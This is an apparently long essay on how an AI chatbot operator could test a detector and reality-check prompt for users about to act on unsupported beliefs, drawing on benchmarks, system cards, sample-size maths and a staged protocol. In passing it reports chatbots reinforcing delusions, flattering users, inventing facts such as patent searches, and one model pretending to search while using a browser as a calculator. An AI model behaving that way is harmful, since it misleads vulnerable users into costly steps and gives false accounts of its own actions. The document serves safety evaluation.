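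Financial losses are easier to verify, but they depend on luck as well as judgment. A founder with a 10 percent chance of success may have made a reasonable bet but will probably lose. The operator needs to record losses because the threshold depends on their average size, but a loss doesn't prove that a flag was correct.

People often abandon a belief only after the damage is done, as Dennis Biesma did during his second hospital stay. Founders also stop believing in sound ideas when the money runs out, and a persistent chatbot could talk someone out of a true belief.

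A review panel comes closest to measuring what matters: whether the user had the relevant facts when choosing. Its members should see only what was known on the day of the flag, since anyone who knows that a firm failed will find warning signs in its business plan. They may also judge unusual plans harshly if the operator asks them whether a plan is wise. A safer question is whether the claim behind the step had any support from outside the conversation.

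The same question provides an outcome for testing an intervention. The operator can count the users who take the costly step within, say, 30 days while the claim still has no outside support. If Helen pays a patent attorney, gets a clean search and then orders the mold, the intervention has worked even though she went ahead. An operator that counted canceled plans instead would record her case as a failure and have an incentive to frighten users into canceling.

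### Expert labels on past conversations

The cheapest way to check a detector is to have experts label old conversations and compare their labels with its flags. This shows whether the detector agrees with informed readers, but not whether those readers are right, because they see only the transcript. They also often disagree with each other.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists used the same rubric to rate 360 mental health replies by language models on eight factors. Reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 means complete agreement and researchers usually want at least 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, with gaps between raters of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Each had a coherent clinical philosophy, so a larger panel would give a steadier average but wouldn't settle who was right.

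More specific criteria seem to help. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) presents criteria, developed with clinical psychologists and psychiatrists, for a good reply to a user with psychosis. Human raters reached substantial agreement using these criteria, and a single language model that applied them did slightly better than several models together. However, the raters were not clinicians, and the prompts did not come from real users.

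Percent agreement can make a detector look more accurate than it is. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a language model and two experts judged whether a counselor's replies in 100 dialogues were harmful. The model agreed with the experts 78 to 87 percent of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39. Two raters who each call 85 replies in 100 harmful will agree on about 75 by chance. Moore and colleagues got a higher kappa, 0.57, on real chat logs. The problem is much worse with rare events. If one conversation in 2,000 is a real case, a program that never flags anything will agree with the experts 99.95 percent of the time.

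OpenAI combined expert and automated labels to evaluate the version of GPT-5 it launched in October 2025. It estimated that 0.07 percent of weekly users and 0.01 percent of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It warned that because these signs are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the figures a great deal. It then measured the new model's replies in such conversations in three ways.

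| Replies | Older model | Result for the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Recent ChatGPT traffic, estimated by OpenAI | August version of GPT-5 | 65% fewer undesired replies |
| Difficult conversations, rated by clinicians (677 cases) | GPT-4o | 39% fewer undesired replies |
| More than 1,000 difficult conversations, rated automatically | Previous GPT-5 | Compliant replies rose from 27% to 92% |

In the last result, undesired replies fell 89 percent, from 73 to 8 in a hundred. The three results differ partly because OpenAI used different conversations and different older models, so they aren't all estimates of the same improvement. The clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77 percent of the time. OpenAI calls this fair but doesn't report how much agreement would be expected by chance.

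The automated score also sets a fairly low bar for an intervention. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, it checks that the model avoided output that the company's policy disallows. A reply can pass that check without making anyone reconsider a plan. All three measurements describe what ChatGPT wrote, so they don't show whether fewer users went on to empty their savings accounts.

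### Simulated users

Simulated users let an operator repeatedly test situations that rarely occur in its own traffic. Aquilina and colleagues, for example, could run the same simulated person through the same crisis with and without a delusion.

In *The Psychogenic Machine*, Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) introduced Psychosis-bench, a set of 16 scripted conversations in which a delusion grows over 12 turns. In the last three turns, the user proposes to act on the delusion and asks for help. The possible harms include financial ruin, isolation and self-harm. The user states the delusion and the plan openly in half the scripts and disguises them as innocent requests in the other half.

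The researchers tested eight widely used models on Psychosis-bench. The models suggested professional or personal support in about a third of the turns where it was appropriate, and in 51 of the 128 conversations they never suggested it. They did worse when the user's plan was disguised, and they were less likely to suggest help over financial ruin than over self-harm, so safety tests that cover only self-harm could miss this weakness. But Psychosis-bench can't show whether challenging a delusion works, because the script is fixed and the user proposes the same step on turn 10 whether the model has challenged the delusion or praised it.

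Paech's *Spiral-Bench* replaces the script with a language model that plays a trusting, suggestible "seeker". The seeker has an advantage over a script because it can respond when the chatbot challenges it. Another model grades the chatbot's replies for protective behavior, such as pushback, and for risky behavior, such as flattery. The standard test has 30 conversations of 20 turns.

Tests like these usually use a model's programming interface, which developers use to build software, rather than the website or app that ordinary people use. For the audit in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, published in April 2026, research assistants pasted a simulated seeker's messages into ChatGPT by hand. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the chat product and through the programming interface, with 14 conversations of 20 turns for each combination. Two assistants marked each good or bad behavior in every reply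 and rated its strength from 1 to 3. The table gives the average total per turn.

| | GPT-4o, interface | GPT-4o, chat product | GPT-5, interface | GPT-5, chat product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad behavior | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Good behavior | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Referring the user to help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the programming interface than in the product. GPT-5 behaved slightly worse in the product, but with so few conversations that difference could easily be chance. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, bad behavior fell by 85 percent through the interface and by about 70 percent in the product, so testing only the interface would have overstated the improvement. The researchers suggest that the product may have extra instructions and safety filters, or may pass sensitive conversations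 to another model. An operator should therefore test the product its users have.

The totals also don't show when referrals happen. In the chat product, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred users to help about equally often, but GPT-4o's referrals peaked at turn 4 and then declined, while GPT-5's peaked near the end. A user who is most likely to act after hours of conversation would be better off with GPT-5.

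The audit is weakest at measuring harmful advice, the behavior that matters most for costly actions. The two research assistants hardly agreed on whether a reply gave harmful advice (kappa 0.13), though they agreed well on whether it referred the user to help (0.73). The seeker was also told to avoid pretending to do things in real life, but in one conversation it announced that it was calling a crisis line, riding in an ambulance and arriving at a hospital. GPT-5 responded positively throughout. A simulated user can agree to see a doctor, but it has no job to lose, so its decisions are poor evidence of what a real person would decide.

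A simulation also stops being informative once every model passes it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports a score of 0.999 out of 1 for mental health in simulated conversations, compared with 1.000 for each of the model's two predecessors. The model's score for emotional reliance fell from 0.995 to 0.963, although the difference could be chance. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model online, and plans to investigate why the two kinds of test disagree.

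### Running silently, then asking users

An operator can next run its detector on live conversations, recording the flags without showing users anything. This shows how many flags to expect each day, how many of them the panel considers real, and whether people who write in a second language set off more false alarms. It also gives an initial estimate of how many users go ahead with their plans without an interruption. But it can't show what a prompt would have done. If 60 percent of flagged users go ahead, a prompt might have stopped anywhere from none to all of them.

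Sensitivity is harder to measure than precision, because the operator has to look for missed cases among conversations the detector did not flag. If reviewers read 3,000 of those at random and find no real case, the rate of missed cases could still plausibly be 1 in 1,000, about twice the base rate for all conversations in Anthropic's data. Reviewers can learn more from the same amount of reading if they take most of their sample from conversations that scored just below the cut-off. They must give each of these less weight in the total, because it stands for fewer conversations.

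The operator usually has to ask users what they did, since many never return to the chat to report it. A follow-up survey should ask about facts, such as whether the user signed the lease and who else looked at the figures beforehand. A survey that asks only whether the user is happy with the decision will have the same problem as using regret as a measure.

People who lost money may prefer not to answer a follow-up survey. Suppose 400 of 1,000 flagged users took the step. If 30 percent of them reply, compared with 60 percent of those who held back, the operator will receive 120 answers from the first group and 360 from the second, and will conclude that 25 percent acted when the true figure is 40 percent. A survey after 30 days can record whether users took the step, but Levitt found the benefits of a big change only after six months, so an operator that wants to know whether sound plans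 succeeded has to ask again later.

If the operator shows a prompt to all flagged users, even a survey that everyone answers can't establish what the prompt achieved, because those users might have changed their minds anyway. The survey question about who else looked at the figures can also make users reconsider, so users who saw a prompt and users who didn't should get the same survey at the same time.

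### Randomizing at each flag

Only random assignment can show that a prompt changed what people did. A micro-randomized trial randomizes whether the assistant shows the prompt each time the detector flags a conversation. Researchers developed this design for phone apps that encourage people to exercise. It suits interventions that the same person may receive many times, and it can show whether a prompt works better on the first flag than on the fifth.

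Tossing a coin for each flag works less well for resignations than for walks. Helen can resign only once, and a prompt on Monday may still be on her mind on Thursday, when the coin comes up tails and she gets no prompt. For large, single steps, it is cleaner to toss the coin once for each plan and treat every later flag about that plan the same way.

The number of people the trial needs depends heavily on the detector's precision. Suppose that among users with an unsupported belief, 60 percent take the costly step without a prompt and 50 percent with one. If a is the share who act in one group and b the share in the other, each group needs about

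n = 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] ÷ (a − b)²

The 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of 5 percent significance and 80 percent power. A useless prompt then has a 5 percent chance of appearing to have an effect, and a prompt that works as well as assumed has an 80 percent chance of producing a significant result.

If every flag were real, a would be 0.6 and b would be 0.5. The formula gives 385 people per group, and the slightly more exact version in statistical software gives about 390. But the detector with 99 percent specificity has a precision of 3.7 percent, so only 2.22 percent of all flagged users would take an unsupported step without the prompt, and 1.85 percent with it. To detect a difference that small, the trial needs about 23,000 flagged conversations per group, each from a different person.

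That figure assumes that the panel can separate unsupported steps from the rest. An operator that counted everyone who signed a lease or resigned would have to detect the same small difference in a count that included thousands of people with sound plans. The last column of the table assumes that 60 percent of the people with sound plans also go ahead, with or without a prompt.

| Share of flags that are real | People per group, counting only unsupported steps | People per group, counting every step |
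|---|---|---|
| 100% | 390 | 390 |
| 28% | 2,600 | 4,900 |
| 3.7% | 23,000 | 276,000 |

A large company could easily collect 46,000 flags. The detector with 99 percent specificity would produce them from about 4.4 million conversations, which would take about an hour on a service with 100 million conversations a day but more than a year on one with 10,000. Raising the specificity to 99.9 percent spares about 20,000 people an unnecessary prompt, but it barely reduces the traffic required because the trial still needs roughly as many real cases. The large company's main difficulty is following up with everyone. If half the users don't answer the survey, it has to enroll twice as many, and the answers it gets may still be unrepresentative.

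The trial must also test for harm to people with sound plans. By the earlier estimate, the question is worthwhile with this detector only if fewer than one owner in 600 gives up. To detect a drop that small with the same power, the trial would need about 1.4 million people with sound plans in each group. With 22,000, it could reliably detect a drop only if about one in 76 gave up. A trial large enough to show that the prompt works can therefore miss enough harm to outweigh the benefit.

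### Probabilities that can be trusted

The rule for intervening compares a probability with a threshold, so the probability has to be accurate. A detector is well calibrated if, among the conversations it gives a probability of 11 percent, about 11 in 100 are real cases. An operator can check this by sorting the conversations from silent running into probability bands, such as 1 to 2 percent and 2 to 5 percent, and comparing each band with the panel's verdicts.

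Detectors often fail this check because their developers trained them on a balanced sample. Suppose half the training conversations were real cases, and the detector gives a new conversation a probability of 90 percent, or odds of 9 to 1. Those odds are based on the assumption that half of all conversations are real cases. If the true base rate is 0.048 percent, the operator has to multiply the odds by about 0.00048, which leaves a probability of 0.43 percent. That is below even the 0.5 percent threshold for asking the café owner the question, but an operator that didn't correct the 90 percent figure would have called his sister.

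Calibration alone doesn't make a detector useful. One that gives every conversation a probability of 0.048 percent is perfectly calibrated and can't tell Helen from anyone else. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed decision curve analysis in 2006 to measure how much good a medical prediction would do at different thresholds. For a threshold t, a detector's net benefit is

net benefit = real cases flagged − false alarms × t ÷ (1 − t)

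The fraction expresses false alarms in terms of real cases, so at the call's threshold of 11 percent, eight false alarms cancel out one real case. Doing nothing always has a net benefit of zero. The table gives the net benefit per million conversations, at a base rate of 0.048 percent, for the two earlier detectors and a stricter one that misses more cases. It uses the thresholds for the question and the call, with the original harm of a false alarm and with ten times that harm.

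| Detector | Question, 0.5% | Question at ten times the cost, 4.8% | Call, 11% | Call at ten times the cost, 56% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 334 | −116 | −865 | −12,110 |
| 80% sensitivity, 99.9% specificity | 379 | 334 | 259 | −865 |
| 60% sensitivity, 99.99% specificity | 288 | 283 | 276 | 163 |

A score of 334 means the detector is as useful as one that finds 334 real cases and raises no false alarms. The strict detector is the worst of the three for the question, where a false alarm does little harm, because it misses 40 percent of real cases. It is the best for the call, and the only one that still beats doing nothing if families mind false alarms ten times as much as the operator assumed. An operator could reasonably use a sensitive detector for questions and a strict one for calls. A decision curve plots the net benefit at every threshold, so people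 who disagree about how much harm a false alarm does can each find the result for their own estimate.

### The people who get no prompt

Half the users in a randomized trial receive no prompt, and some of them will lose money that a prompt might have saved. Doctors accept untreated groups when nobody knows whether a treatment does more good than harm. The same uncertainty applies to a reality-check question, which may discourage sound plans as well as bad ones.

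The operator owes Helen the truth about the patent search, and no experiment justifies withholding it. Both groups in the trial should get the retraction, and the operator can randomize what comes with it, such as the suggestion to pay an attorney. This requires a larger trial, because the retraction alone will stop some people from acting. If the suggestion reduces the share of people who act by 5 percentage points instead of 10, the trial needs about four times as many people.

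Users whose lives seem to be in danger should be excluded from the trial. The same limit applies to silent running. A reviewer who reads that a confused man is leaving tonight for an address that a chatbot made up must do more than record the flag.

The operator should ask users for consent beforehand and explain that it will sometimes withhold a prompt. People who agree may be more cautious than people who refuse, so the results may not apply to everyone. The operator should still ask, because users who later discovered that a company had watched them sign a lease without warning them, for the sake of an experiment, would have good reason to be angry.

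### Users who learn to hide their plans

A user who finds the prompts annoying can stop mentioning her plans or say they are a friend's. The number of flags then falls, and the operator may conclude that fewer people are in trouble.

Concealment can also make an ineffective prompt look effective in a trial. Suppose 60 percent of users with an unsupported belief act, whether or not they see the prompt. If one in six of those who act after seeing it conceals having acted, the operator will record a rate of 50 percent in that group, which is the drop that the sample-size calculation assumed.

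The operator shouldn't rely on what users later type into the chat. Outside researchers could instead survey users and promise not to pass individual answers to the operator. They should also survey a random sample of users whom the detector never flagged. If flags become rarer while that sample reports as many costly steps as before, users have probably learned what not to write.

### When the model changes

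A threshold that works for one model may be wrong for the next. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared its October 2025 results for the GPT-5 API with Spiral-Bench results from August for the same 14 opening messages. In August the model had shown about ten times as much bad behavior as good. In October the ratio was roughly reversed, although the model's name was the same. A likely reason is that OpenAI had updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October.

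A threshold can become less reliable even when the model improves. If a new model invents fewer patent searches, the detector will have fewer real cases to catch, and a larger share of its flags will be false alarms.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to test a new model on realistic conversations before anyone uses it. The company takes past ChatGPT conversations, stripped of identifying details, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write a replacement. Automated graders then count undesired replies. After release, OpenAI applies the same graders to real traffic and checks its forecasts. For 20 kinds of undesired behavior across several GPT-5 models, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

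Williams, Sheahan and colleagues simulated deployment to predict how models would behave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they report that GPT-5.4 sometimes used a browser as a calculator while pretending to search, and that it did so 21 times as often as they had predicted. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses the same method to forecast that disallowed replies about mental health would fall from 0.03 to 0.02 percent. OpenAI made many such comparisons and accepted a 10 percent risk of a false positive in each, so the predicted fall could be due to chance.

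An operator could replay the messages in which users announced a costly step and see whether the new model withdraws the unsupported claim behind it. This method can't measure behavior rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. It also regenerates only one reply, so the earlier part of each conversation still comes from the old model, and a new model that slowly talks people into things over three weeks could pass. A replay also doesn't show what the user would have done after reading the new reply, so the operator has to ask real users again to find out.

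### A protocol with the pass marks set first

The operator should publish its outcome, thresholds and pass marks before it collects any data. By the end of a trial, the company will have spent a year on the feature and will be tempted to count steps within 7 days instead of 30 if that makes the prompt look better. Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses in advance, including that their forecasts for GPT-5.4 would be more accurate than assuming nothing had changed since the previous model. The data did not support that hypothesis, and because it was registered, readers can see that the method failed a test its developers had chosen.

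A protocol for the reality-check question could have five stages. The pass marks are suggestions, and an operator could justify different ones if it chose them before running the protocol.

| Stage | What the operator does | Pass mark | If the test fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Expert labels | A panel reads 500 past conversations, half of them flagged | Kappa of at least 0.6 on whether the claim had outside support | Rewrite the panel's question and use new conversations |
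| 2. Simulated users | Simulated users who pay, book or resign talk to the actual product, alongside novelists and people who have checked their facts | The assistant asks before the step in 90% of real cases, and in at most 1% of the others | Change the detector and write new scenarios |
| 3. Silent running | The detector runs for four weeks, and the panel reads 500 flags from each large group of users | Precision is above the question's threshold in every group, even at the low end of the 95% confidence interval | Use a stricter cut-off and repeat |
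| 4. Randomized trial | Half the flagged users get the question, and outside researchers ask all of them what they did | Significantly fewer unsupported steps, and a 95% confidence interval that rules out a fall of more than 1.5 percentage points in sound plans | Withdraw the question |
| 5. Release | A small random group continues without the question, and stages 2 and 3 start again after each model change | Both stages still pass, and no harm to sound plans appears as the data grow | Suspend the question until it passes again |

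At a precision of 3.7 percent, 500 flags would include about 18 real cases, enough to show that precision is above 0.5 percent. The limit of 1.5 points in stage 4 is far looser than one in 600 because a trial of this size can't support a tighter one. The random group in stage 5 is meant to tighten the limit over time, and until then the operator should treat the release as provisional.

If the question fails at stage 4, the assistant should still correct its own false claims, because that duty doesn't depend on how many users change their plans.
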